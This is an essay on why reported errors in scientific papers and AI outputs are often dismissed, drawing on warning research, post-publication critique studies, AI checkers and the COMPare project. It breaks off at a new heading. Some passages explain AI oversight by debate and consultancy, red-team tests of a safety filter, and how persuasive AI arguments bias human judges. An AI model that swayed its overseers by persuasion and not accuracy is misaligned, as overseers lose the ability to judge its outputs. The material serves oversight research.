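# Why people dismiss reported errors, and how to get valid criticism of AI outputs acted on

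## What has to happen before a valid criticism changes a decision?

When somebody reports an error in a scientific paper, a computer program or an answer from an AI system, somebody else usually has to decide whether the error is real, and that person often rejects a correct report. Journal editors face this problem with letters about papers they have published, programmers with comments on their code, and companies with the findings of teams they hire to attack their own products. AI has made the problem bigger because AI systems now produce more work than people can check line by line, as well as a growing share of the criticism.

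A manager asks an AI system for a report on a possible supplier, and the report gives the supplier's revenue growth last year as 41%. A second AI system reads the report and comments that the figure is wrong, because the supplier's accounts show 14%. The manager has to decide which figure to believe before signing a contract. The second system is the critic, the person or AI system that reports a flaw in a piece of work. The defender is the author of the work, or whoever argues that it is sound. In this case, the first system is the defender if the manager asks it to reply. The manager is the judge, who decides whether the criticism is correct. A criticism is valid if the work really has the flaw it points to, and a judge upholds a criticism by deciding that it is correct. The manager could make a mistake by keeping a false 41%, or by replacing a true 41% because the critic misread the accounts.

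Microsoft sells something similar in Researcher, a research tool inside its Copilot assistant. With the Critique option, a GPT model writes a report and a Claude model reviews it before delivery, according to Microsoft. In *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, on the company's blog, gauravanand (2026) explained that the reviewing model also writes the improved version. The user therefore doesn't judge any of the criticisms. Another option, Council, shows the user complete reports from two models with a summary of where they disagree. Critique saves the user time, but it leaves nobody outside the system to catch a mistaken criticism before it alters the report.

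### The steps from report to change

*A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) lists reasons why computer users fail to act on security messages. Cranor based this checklist on an older model from research on warnings, in which a message passes through several stages between its source and the receiver's behaviour, though she cautions that people may skip or repeat stages. Applied to criticism, her checklist gives six points at which a valid report can fail to change a decision.

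A valid criticism has to reach whoever makes the decision, and it may never do so. Technical faults or deliberate interference can stop it. Developers also tune AI critics to withhold doubtful comments, some of which are correct. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, accepted losing some correct comments when they built OpenAI's AI code reviewer, because programmers bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms.

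A comment that arrives may go unread. Cranor cites an eye-tracking study in which most visitors to secure websites did not look for the padlock icon that marked an encrypted connection. People also stop noticing signals they see often. A designer can force attention, for instance by blocking the manager from exporting the report until they answer the comment, but people who are often interrupted over small matters learn to ignore serious interruptions too.

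In Cranor's account, understanding a message requires knowing both what it means and what to do about it. "Growth figure inconsistent with source" gives the manager little help with either, while "Page 12 of the accounts gives 14%" shows what is wrong and where to look.

The manager may then read and understand the comment but think the critic is mistaken. This is more likely if the same source has raised false alarms before, and expertise may not prevent it. Cranor writes that experts follow complicated warnings better than novices do, but are also more inclined to second-guess a warning and may wrongly conclude that the danger is small.

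Even a judge who believes a criticism won't act on it if they think the flaw is unimportant. Sometimes they are right. If the manager is choosing on price alone, an error in the growth figure may be irrelevant. At other times, they treat the flaw as unimportant because that is convenient. A security message, for example, interrupts what a person is doing, and someone who minds the delay more than the risk will dismiss it.

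Finally, the judge may accept the criticism and the decision may still not change. The contract may already be signed, or the manager may correct the table but leave the old figure in the summary. Cranor uses two terms from the design theorist Don Norman for this. People face a "gulf of execution" when they can't work out how to do what they intend, and a "gulf of evaluation" when they can't tell whether what they did worked.

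In medicine, criticism that gets a trial retracted often leaves the systematic reviews that used the trial unchanged. These reviews pool the trials on a medical question, and doctors' guidelines often rest on them. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a 2025 study that found 1,330 retracted trials in the analyses of 847 systematic reviews, and reports that only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction. That figure doesn't show why the others weren't. Some reviewers may never have heard of the retraction, while others may have decided that it made no difference. An automatic alert would help the first group but do little for the second, so anyone who wants to improve the process needs to know why reviews go uncorrected.

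### Why AI developers want people to judge criticism

These steps matter particularly to AI companies because they use human judgements to train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people compare a model's outputs and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Mistakenly preferring a bad answer therefore trains the model to give more like it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes human judgement as the ultimate basis of AI oversight, and humans as fast becoming the weak link as outputs grow longer and more complex.

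One proposed remedy is to use AI to criticize AI outputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. A second AI system could look for flaws and point to a few lines, and a person could quickly judge whether those lines defeat the purpose of the contract. The proposal works only if judging a criticism is easier than finding the flaw.

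*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code but also invented problems. Another AI system may not be a reliable judge either. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of machine-learning research proposals that differed by one planted flaw and asked them to pick the sounder one. The models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the two proposals affected their choices. Real reviewing is harder because a proposal may have several interrelated weaknesses and no corrected version to compare it with. This is a good reason not to leave judging to models alone, though it does not show that people would do better.

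In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. This addresses the worry about unreliable critics by giving every critic an opponent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had one debater defend a true statement and the other a false one. Each spoke three times in at most 100 words, and the judge then picked a statement. Debate can work only if lies are harder to sustain than to expose. Shah and colleagues treat that as an open question, and experiments on whether debate helps judges have had mixed results.

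In consultancy, the usual comparison, one AI system argues for one answer, whether right or wrong, and the judge can question it but hears no opponent. Researchers use it as a stand-in for ordinary human feedback, where a person weighs a single persuasive answer alone.

A red team is a group that attacks a system or plan to find its flaws. Shah and colleagues describe a test that begins with the developer's written argument that a system is safe. The red team picks an assumption in that argument, for example that a filter catches requests for help with biological weapons, and tries to make it fail. If the attack succeeds, the developer decides whether the argument still holds, even though it has an obvious interest in concluding that it does.

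### What a flag tells the judge

Precision and recall measure how good a critic is. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports. Improving one tends to worsen the other. A critic that comments on every doubtful sentence will miss few flaws but raise many false alarms, which are reports of flaws that aren't there. Commenting only when certain reduces false alarms but misses more real flaws.

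How far a flag should move the judge depends on the critic's habits and on how common flaws are to begin with. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

P(flaw | flag) = P(flag | flaw) × P(flaw) / [P(flag | flaw) × P(flaw) + P(flag | sound) × P(sound)]

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose that 20% of AI-written reports contain a flaw, and that a noisy critic flags 80% of the flawed reports and 20% of the sound ones. The top line is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the bottom line is 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so a flag raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to 50%. A flag from a careful critic, which also catches 80% of the flawed reports but flags only 5% of the sound ones, raises the chance to 80%. A flag from a critic told to attack everything leaves the chance at 20%, because that critic flags every report.

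Counting the flags in a batch of 100 reports gives the same results:

| Critic | Flags on the 20 flawed reports | Flags on the 80 sound reports | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 16 | 16 | 50% | 80% |
| Careful | 16 | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| Attacks everything | 20 | 80 | 20% | 100% |

These figures slightly overstate how well all three critics perform, because they count every flag on a flawed report as naming the real flaw. If a critic flags a flawed report for the wrong reason, that flag is still a false alarm.

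The chance that a flagged report is flawed depends as much on how common flaws are as on the critic. If the AI system that writes the reports improves until only 2% are flawed, a report flagged by the careful critic has a 25% chance of being flawed, and one flagged by the noisy critic less than 8%, even though neither critic has changed. A judge who relies on how often the critics' flags used to be right will now trust them too much.

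A debater is a critic that attacks everything, because a debater's task is to oppose the other side whether or not it is right. A red team that must submit objections to every plan is in much the same position. The fact that such a critic objects carries no information, so the judge can learn only from what the criticism says and what the judge can check. Suppose the manager opens the accounts at the page the critic named, and that such checks bear out 90% of valid criticisms and 10% of invalid ones. If the page does show 14%, the chance of a flaw rises from 20% to 69%. If the critic had written only that the report "lacks rigour", the manager would have had no page to check, and the chance would have stayed at 20%.

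### When dismissal is reasonable

Dismissing a reported error is therefore sometimes rational. Checking takes time, and it is worthwhile only when the chance of a real flaw, multiplied by the loss a correction would prevent, exceeds the value of that time. If a check takes the manager 30 minutes and a wrong figure would take two hours to repair later, a 50% chance of a flaw makes the check worthwhile, because it saves an hour of repair on average. At a 20% chance, it saves an average of 24 minutes, which is less than the check takes.

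Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, made this case for computer users, whom security experts tended to call lazy. He calculated that if an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, following the advice to prevent it must take each user less than one second a day, or it wastes more time than it saves. As far as he could determine, every website certificate warning users saw was a false alarm, so it was sensible to click past them all.

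This argument has limits that matter for AI. The users Herley described could ignore advice partly because banks refunded most of their losses to fraud. Someone judging a criticism can likewise dismiss it without personal risk if other people would bear the damage from an error. Large potential losses also justify more checking, so even a 2% chance deserves a thorough investigation if the flaw could let an AI system help somebody build a weapon. And ignoring a noisy critic, even if sensible on average, means missing that critic's valid criticisms.

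The aim is for judges to uphold valid criticism and reject the rest. Making criticism more persuasive doesn't necessarily achieve this. Of the noisy critic's 32 flags, 16 are valid. A judge who upholds half of the valid flags and half of the false alarms gets 16 verdicts right. If more convincing writing leads the judge to uphold three quarters of both kinds, the judge recognizes four more real flaws, but four more sound reports are changed needlessly, and the number of correct verdicts is still 16. A judge who upholds three quarters of the valid flags and only one quarter of the false alarms gets 24 right.

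It is easy to persuade people without making their judgements more accurate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories, most of which gave one side a rhetorical device such as jargon or padding. With all the devices pooled, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used one, although the researchers had given them to accusers of the innocent as often as to accusers of the culprit. People can over-rely on an AI by following its judgement when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by failing to use its judgement when it is right. Shah and colleagues warn that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation along with the answer may defer to the AI every time, which could cancel the benefit of having a person there.

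## What happens after an error in a published paper is reported?

A reader who finds an error in a published paper can write to the authors, complain privately to the journal, submit a critical letter for publication or post a comment online. The journal's editor usually decides whether the criticism is valid. An editor who upholds it can publish a correction, also called an erratum, or retract the paper to tell readers not to rely on it. If the editor can't decide yet, the journal can publish an expression of concern, a warning that the paper may be unreliable. In most cases that researchers have followed, the journal published none of these editorial notices.

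### Getting a criticism into print

For *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022) read the policies of 330 journals, the 15 in each of 22 disciplines with the highest impact factors (a measure of how often a journal's recent articles are cited). They found that 207 (63%) accepted criticism of papers they had already published, including all 15 journals in clinical medicine but only two of the 15 in mathematics. Of the 123 that did not, 83 belonged to the Committee on Publication Ethics, under whose guidelines journals should allow debate after publication, on their own pages or on an outside site.

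Journals that accept criticism often restrict it. Among those that set numerical limits, the medians were 1,000 words and 12 weeks after publication, but medical journals were much stricter. *The New England Journal of Medicine* allowed letters of up to 175 words within three weeks, and *The Lancet* up to 250 words within two weeks. 175 words is enough to point out a wrong number but hardly enough to explain why a statistical analysis is unsound, and a critic who needs to obtain the data first will miss the deadline. Some of the strictest journals also took web comments, usually with looser limits. *Neurology* sensibly waived its eight-week deadline for letters about possible errors in the data.

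Brewin (2023) notes in *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique* that some psychology journals require a commentary to contain new data or a reanalysis, which excludes critics who have only noticed that a table contradicts the text. The *Journal of Applied Psychology* handles factual errors through a one-page statement written by the original authors, not the critic. Brewin adds that it is often unclear where to send a complaint, and that some journals may charge authors to correct other people's mistakes.

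To measure how often critiques get published, Hardwicke and colleagues took ten random research articles from 2018 from each of the 207 journals (one small journal had only six). In 2021 they searched the web pages of these 2,066 articles for links to critiques. They found links for 39 articles, or 1.9%, and none in 15 of the 22 disciplines. This method misses critiques that the journal didn't link to the original article and any on outside websites. The researchers also found that critiques made up 5.6% of the items these journals published, so the 1.9% figure is probably too low. Even so, the great majority of papers in these journals attract no criticism that a reader of the paper would see.

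The 39 articles drew 58 critiques. Authors replied to 44, and in 41 of those replies they asserted that their main claims were unchanged. Only four replies contained new analyses and only two contained new data. Two of the 58 critiques led to a correction.

Hardwicke and colleagues did not assess whether the authors were right, so we can't assume that the 41 refusals were wrongful. Forty-five of the critiques challenged the interpretation of results, on which competent people can differ, and 51 offered no data or analysis of their own. The critics had little to work with, since only three critiques concerned an article that stated its data were available. A valid criticism can also leave the main claim standing, as when an author has misreported a secondary result. To judge the replies, outsiders need to be able to check the criticism against a record, as the COMPare project could when it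 wrote to medical journals about misreported trial outcomes.

### Private complaints and public ones

Critics who doubt that a journal will listen can publicize errors themselves. Paul Brookes, a biomedical researcher at the University of Rochester, ran an anonymous blog in the second half of 2012 about suspicious data in published papers. Anonymous correspondents mostly sent him images of western blots, a laboratory test for proteins, that seemed to contain reused or spliced parts. When legal threats forced him to close the site in January 2013, he had not yet posted the problems documented in 223 papers. Because the correspondents had also sent their complaints to journals, universities and funders, Brookes could compare what happened to these papers with what happened to the 274 he had discussed publicly. He followed both sets until December 2013 and reported the results in *Internet publicity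 of data problems in the bioscience literature* (2014).

| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 274 | 223 |
| Retracted | 16 (5.8%) | 2 (0.9%) |
| Corrected | 47 (17.2%) | 5 (2.2%) |
| Laboratories with at least one paper corrected or retracted | 28 of 75 | 6 of 62 |
| Average year of publication | 2007.5 | 2004.8 |

The retraction rate was about 6.5 times higher in the public set, and the correction rate was about 7.7 times higher. In an interview with PeerJ, which published his study, Brookes said publicity was the most likely explanation for so large a gap, though other factors could account for some of it (*Interview with an author Paul Brookes*).

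Nobody assigned papers to the two sets at random, so the gap is only a correlation. Which papers stayed private depended largely on when the legal threats came, so the private complaints were made later. Journals had roughly 11 to 14 months to act on them before Brookes stopped counting, compared with 12 to 18 months for the public ones. The private papers were also nearly three years older on average, and journals may find it harder to investigate old data. In some cases, Brookes had only an anonymous correspondent's word that the journal knew of the problem. If that happened more often in the private set, some of the "ignored" complaints may never have reached a journal.

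The numbers are also small. One more retraction in the private set would have cut the ratio from 6.5 to 4.3. Papers from the same laboratory tend to have the same outcome, because one investigation can lead to several corrections, so 274 papers from 75 laboratories are weaker evidence than 274 unconnected ones. Nobody else can check Brookes's coding, because he can't release the list of papers for fear that people would read it as a list of accusations.

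I would not expect these problems to explain away a sevenfold difference, but they make its true size very uncertain.

Publicity could also make journals act on valid complaints they would otherwise have ignored, or on false alarms. The count doesn't separate these two effects. Brookes had checked the images himself with forensic software, but no independent judge decided which complaints were valid.

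When journals acted on at least one of a laboratory's flagged papers, Brookes found that they acted on an average of 62% of that laboratory's flagged papers in the public set and 27% in the private set. He thinks institutions take a complaint more seriously when they can see other complaints about the same laboratory, which might explain the difference. He also describes a case that would be hard to count as either action or inaction. About three months after he reported fabricated data in a supplementary file, the journal's website carried a new file with the problem data replaced and no correction notice.

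Much of this public criticism now appears on PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on a published paper, anonymously if they wish. *How do journals deal with problematic articles* (Ortega and Delgado-Quirós, 2023) collected comments up to January 2020 and identified 14,290 papers in which commenters had alleged errors or misconduct. Journals had issued a notice for 21.5% of them, close to the 23% in Brookes's public set. The rate was 21.1% for honest errors, 20.5% for manipulated data or images, and 29.4% for plagiarism and other publishing fraud. The rate was only 4.3% when commenters just disputed a paper's methods or interpretation.

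Differences between journals were larger. Among the ten journals with the most accused papers, the *Journal of Biological Chemistry* had issued notices for 38.2% of its accused papers and *Oncotarget* for 13.0%. A critic's chance of success seems to depend a good deal on which editor receives the complaint, although the complaints may also have differed in quality.

Corrections took 296 days from the PubPeer comment and retractions took 541, so some of the recent cases were probably still open. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós extended the trend from earlier years and estimated that journals would eventually issue notices for 34.1% of the accused papers published in 2019. A larger uncertainty is how many accusations were valid, because PubPeer does not check whether comments are correct and an unknown number of the papers without a notice were false alarms. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós cite two earlier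 studies of papers in which official investigations had already found misconduct. Journals had acted on 73% of the papers in one study and 83% in the other. Editors evidently respond much more often after another body has found misconduct, though they still took no action on about a fifth of those papers.

In *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (2026), Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist who blogs as deevybee, examined 800 papers with at least 100 citations that journals had retracted or withdrawn between 2021 and 2025. She found that 58% had a PubPeer comment before the retraction, and that ten prolific commenters had written the first comment on 27% of the 800. This is consistent with the low response rate that Ortega and Delgado-Quirós found, because most of these retracted papers could have drawn comments first even though most papers that draw accusations never get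 a notice. The comments may not have caused the retractions, since a journal may already have been investigating. But Bishop argues that publishers don't retract papers lightly, because it is costly and embarrassing, so the comments deserve to be taken seriously. She suggests that each publisher have an employee read the new comments every day, which she says takes about 40 minutes.

Even when a journal acts, it may not fix the problem. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* reports suspect images in 243 articles on bleeding around the brain, 231 of which nobody had flagged before. Journals had corrected 55 articles, but nine of those still had image problems afterwards.

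### What later readers do with a retraction

A retraction is supposed to stop other researchers from relying on a paper. Citations to most papers rise for a few years and then decline, so a drop after retraction may not be caused by the retraction. *Self-correction in science* (Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl, 2022) therefore compared more than 3,000 retracted papers with a similar number of others from the same journals and years. Yearly citations per retracted paper fell 60% after retraction, from 4.85 to 1.93, while those per comparison paper rose from 3.88 to 4.73 over the same periods.

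Retraction therefore has a substantial effect, but many citations continue, and few of them mention the retraction. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction, and only 722 (5.4%) mentioned that it had been retracted. Laboratory studies show that people can keep using a claim after learning that it is false, but many of the citing authors may never have seen the retraction notice. Someone who saved a copy of the paper before its retraction has no particular reason to look it up again.

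A 2026 study found that journal notices about problems in papers had no clear effect on citations. Its four authors had written to journals in 2019 about 172 papers on clinical trials by one nutrition researcher, alleging unethical conduct and irregular data, among other problems. According to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds*, journals had since retracted 23 of the papers, published expressions of concern about 38 and attached other notices to 41, leaving 70 with no notice. Citations to papers with and without notices peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined similarly.

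Delay may explain part of the difference from the larger study. The notices appeared on average five years after publication, when citations were about to fall anyway and other authors had already built on the trials. Kühberger and colleagues also found that late retractions had a weaker effect. Papers retracted within two years received 70% fewer citations afterwards than their comparison papers, while those retracted later received 52% fewer. The two studies also used different comparisons. The 70 papers without notices came from the same researcher and had faced the same accusations, so if readers had become wary of all his work, comparing the two groups would not show it. Most of the notices were also milder than a retraction, and some appeared only on the article's web page, where databases did not pick them up.

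Jodi Schneider, who studies the use of retracted papers, doubted that results for one researcher's work would hold generally. The study team replied that the trials had appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers, which makes it unlikely that one careless publisher explains the result.

In medicine, citations to trials that journals don't retract after a complaint may matter more than citations to retracted ones. Critics of the same body of work reported in The BMJ that journals had retracted only 22 of 157 trials more than five years after being alerted. The other 135 had 1,989 citations in systematic reviews, clinical guidelines and consensus statements.

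*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that removing retracted trials from reviews changed the direction of the combined result in 8.4% of the affected analyses and its statistical significance in 16.0%. Most results would therefore keep their direction and significance, but a reviewer can't know whether a particular result would without redoing the calculation. Evidence from 68 distorted reviews had reached 157 guideline documents. Telling reviewers about a retraction does not seem to be enough to get the calculation redone. In a randomised trial presented at the Peer Review Congress, emailing more of a review's authors brought more replies but no more corrections.

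### When the critic is a program

In 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, used a program called statcheck to criticise more psychology papers than any person could check by hand. Statcheck looks for inconsistent p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and it can be calculated from two other numbers that psychologists normally print beside it. If a paper reports a t-test with 28 degrees of freedom and a t-value of 2.20, the p-value should be about .036. If the paper gives .004 instead, at least one of the numbers is probably wrong. However, if the test was one-sided, the correct p-value would be half as large, .018, and a program that assumed a two-sided test would wrongly flag it as an error.

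Hartgerink ran statcheck on more than 50,000 papers. According to Retraction Watch's *Here’s why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer entries*, he posted a report on each paper to PubPeer, whether or not the program had found a mistake, and the authors received an email. His earlier research suggested that about half of psychology papers contained a statistical error and that one in eight contained an error that affected a statistical conclusion.

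Many authors were unhappy. The executive board of the German Psychological Society objected in *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016). According to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, the board criticised how Hartgerink had disclosed the results and wrote that many researchers disliked being exposed without a chance to defend themselves. The board also worried that nobody knew how often statcheck missed errors or raised false alarms, as the program's developers acknowledged in their *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016). Some false alarms were already public when Hartgerink replied two days later under the same title, agreeing that statcheck sometimes made mistakes and saying he was rescanning the papers with a newer version.

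Since the start of 2017, the psychology publisher PsychOpen has run the program statcheck on every research article it accepts and asked authors to correct any inconsistencies before publication. At that stage an author can explain a false alarm in private, and fixing a real error causes little embarrassment. The author also still wants the publisher to publish the article. No experiment has separated the effects of these advantages, but together they make the same kind of report much easier to act on. It is less clear what happened to the PubPeer reports, which Ortega and Delgado-Quirós excluded from their sample as automated posts.

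Statcheck can only test one kind of arithmetic, whereas language models can examine a paper's whole argument. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reported in August that AI agents were finding faults in decades-old papers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested models on a benchmark of errors in policy research. The best model in July 2026 found 99% of the errors, up from around 30% for the first reasoning models 18 months earlier. The study measured precision with a different model, so we can't tell from this result how many false alarms the best model would raise.

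*To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to search papers from leading AI conferences and a journal for mistakes that could be verified objectively, such as errors in formulas, calculations and tables. Human experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. Most were minor. The papers' own authors and publishers took no part in this count, so it measures the checker's precision and doesn't show how often reported mistakes would be corrected.

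A much-publicised audit of astrophysics papers in November 2026 did worse when experts checked it. The project used Claude Opus 5.5 and announced 872 major errors, saying it had audited 50,000 papers. According to *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026), most of those papers had received only a shallow screening for problems such as plagiarism and chatbot text, and the 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers. Durrett is a computer scientist, but his colleague Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, checked a few of the entries. The first disputed a claim that simulations of galaxies matched observations. Torrey did not consider the claim an error, because he thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. He found the AI's proposed replacement barely readable, and it was based on a single calibration that astronomers generally avoid relying on.

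Torrey chose papers he knew, and a handful of entries is too few to estimate the precision for all 872. Still, the contrast with the GPT-5 checker makes sense. An expert can settle a dispute over a formula by working it out. But whether simulations "match" observations is partly a matter of judgement, so an AI critic can present a difference of opinion as an error.

Invented references are easier to verify, since a cited paper either exists or doesn't. An automated check of 97.1 million references in biomedical papers found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, with a precision of 91%, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Retraction Watch asked publishers what they would do for its article *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. One said it returns articles with suspect references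 to their authors and usually rejects submissions with more than a few. PLOS was exploring automatic screening across its journals. Five other publishers did not answer in the short time available. Screening new submissions should prevent some future errors, but it doesn't correct the 2,810 papers already published.

Mathematicians can often confirm an AI's criticism and still have nowhere to publish it. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen papers in his field. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. One was his own 2023 paper, where the mistake was in a calculation he had long doubted. He writes that mathematicians rarely correct such mistakes publicly and instead share corrections informally, which doesn't help a newcomer who reads only the paper.

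Correction can be much faster when the author controls the publication. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts produced with an internal AI model, and the next day it withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI did not have to persuade an outside editor, and a sign error is hard to dispute.

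## Why do authors and editors reject criticism that is correct?

In 41 of the 44 author replies that Hardwicke and colleagues examined, the authors said their main claims were unchanged, but nobody had established which authors were right. To find out why people reject correct criticism, researchers need criticisms that outsiders can check. The COMPare project at the University of Oxford came close to providing them when it wrote to medical journals about a kind of error that left publicly available evidence.

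### Fifty-eight letters about the same kind of error

Before a clinical trial starts, the researchers should list the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths or blood pressure after six months, in a public registry or a written plan called a protocol. They should also say which outcomes are primary, meaning the main test of the treatment. Without such a list, they could measure many outcomes and report only those that came out well. If a treatment does nothing and the researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Under CONSORT, a widely used set of guidelines for reporting trials, researchers should therefore report every outcome they specified in advance. They may change the list later, but they must declare and explain the change in the paper.

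Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials published during six weeks in late 2015 by five leading medical journals, all listed as CONSORT endorsers. One researcher compared each paper with a protocol from before the trial began or, if there was none, with the last registry entry from before that date. A second researcher verified the comparison, and a senior academic then repeated it. This process took between one and seven hours per trial. The team counted any declared change as correct reporting, whatever the reason for it. Even so, 58 trials (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. Across all 67, the authors left out about 45% of the secondary outcomes they had specified and added 365 new outcomes without saying so.

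For each of the 58 trials, the team sent the journal a correction letter by its deadline. The letters followed standard templates and gave only the discrepancies and the breach of CONSORT. They didn't mention the authors' motives or possible harm to patients. Because the letters were so alike, differences in the responses probably had more to do with who was responding. The team also put its working online, where authors and editors had good reason to look for mistakes, and learned of two mistakes among 756 discrepancies. Others may have gone unreported, but false alarms can't explain why journals rejected most of the letters.

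| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) | 20 | 0 | |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 | 150 days on average |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 | |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | None (online) |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2 | None (online) |

Journals published 23 of the 58 letters (40%), after a median delay of 99 days. Two journals published every letter they received, but they received only seven between them and posted them as online comments, although *Annals* later printed two. *The Lancet* has a two-week deadline for letters but took up to 257 days to print one. Published letters rarely led to corrections. The *BMJ* formally corrected one trial but not another with similar problems, *Annals* corrected a statement about data sharing in one paper, and the other journals corrected nothing.

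### How the authors replied

Twenty research teams replied in print or online. In a companion paper with the same main title, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) sorted the replies by type of argument.

Some authors answered a criticism that COMPare hadn't made. One team, which had left three of its 11 secondary outcomes out of its paper, replied that the only deviation it could see was recruiting 691 patients instead of 600, and that this was hardly "a hanging offence". Others questioned whether the discussion should take place at all. The team behind another *BMJ* trial wrote that expert peer review was enough to improve science, and that COMPare's critical approach placed it outside the research community.

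Another response was to ask for trust. The team behind PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for stubborn high blood pressure, said that eight academics with no vested interests had devised the research programme. That may well be true, but readers still need to know which outcomes the team chose in advance, because honest researchers can also be misled by a chance result.

A few authors misdescribed their own papers. One team said its methods section made clear that physician-diagnosed pneumonia was not a primary outcome, but the paper called it the "co-primary outcome". Finally, some replies made a technical point that didn't answer the criticism. One team blamed the word limit for not fully describing two of its three primary outcomes, although its paper included 16 outcomes that it had not specified in advance.

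Eight teams clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy, and two of them did so without caveats or further mistakes. One team explained, for example, that it had accidentally left assisted vaginal delivery out of its analysis plan. Goldacre and colleagues count these eight out of all 58 misreported trials, which makes the trial teams look worse than they should. Journals had rejected the letters about 35 of these trials, so those teams had no published criticism to answer. Of the 20 teams that replied, eight acknowledged a discrepancy.

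COMPare classified these replies to its own criticism, and nobody independent did so. Readers can check the pneumonia example against the paper, but whether a remark about the difficulty of running trials is a "diversion" depends more on the reader.

### The editors' case against COMPare

*Annals* published an 850-word critique of the COMPare project. The journal's editors wrote that outcomes chosen at the start can turn out to be poor, and that specifying them in advance was "not an altar at which to worship". In *Where does Annals of Internal Medicine stand on outcome switching*, Goldacre (2016) replied that COMPare did not object to changes as long as authors declared them. The editors had also written that they ask authors to describe major changes, so they seemed to accept the rule they were criticising COMPare for applying.

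They also objected that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and said they relied mainly on protocols. However, none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, so readers could not check the source the editors preferred. The complaint about vagueness was stronger. One trial's registry entry listed "glycaemic control" as a primary outcome without naming a measure. COMPare assumed this meant HbA1c, a standard blood test for long-term sugar levels, while the editors said the authors had defined it differently. According to Goldacre, HbA1c showed no significant change and appeared in the paper as a secondary outcome. The paper presented two other measures, which did change significantly, as primary. This criticism is less certain than one about a missing outcome, because the registry entry can't prove what the authors originally meant. But the entry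 shows how a vague plan lets researchers choose a measure after seeing the results.

NEJM's editors mainly argued that they had found no "clinically meaningful discrepancies" that required a correction, according to emails quoted in Retraction Watch's *Top journals give mixed response to learning published trials didn't proceed as planned* (2016). Goldacre answered that tolerating harmless switches gives cover to researchers who switch outcomes to mislead. An editor could reasonably think that one missing secondary outcome doesn't deserve a printed letter, but switching isn't always harmless. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review in which eight studies had examined how switching affected statistical significance, and switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

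NEJM also disputed some of the facts, giving journalists a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of a hepatitis C trial. COMPare rejected all six. In one case, COMPare had said the paper left out patients' response four weeks after treatment ended. The editors pointed to a table that gave results for the fourth week of treatment, which is a different outcome.

*JAMA* complained that COMPare's letters were repetitive and too vague about which outcomes were wrong. COMPare removed the repetition from its remaining letters and named every misreported outcome, but *JAMA* published none of these letters and stopped replying. Vagueness was probably not the deciding reason for the rejections. *JAMA* had also said that it wouldn't ordinarily consider letters that simply pointed out unpublished secondary outcomes, an objection that more detail could not overcome.

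Both *JAMA* and *NEJM* said they lacked the space to report every outcome. Yet the trials published in *JAMA* added an average of 4.1 undeclared new outcomes each, and those in *NEJM* added 2.9.

Some of this was a dispute about which standard applied. NEJM said it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, although it was on the list of endorsers. A commenter on the blog post *They misreport their experiments and don't fess up when they've been caught* likened COMPare to accountants who write a set of rules and then treat any disagreement with them as a character flaw. This is a fair complaint about how COMPare classified replies, since it listed disagreement with its general approach among the authors' rhetorical techniques, but it does not excuse an author who denies what the paper plainly says.

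### People give their own view too much weight

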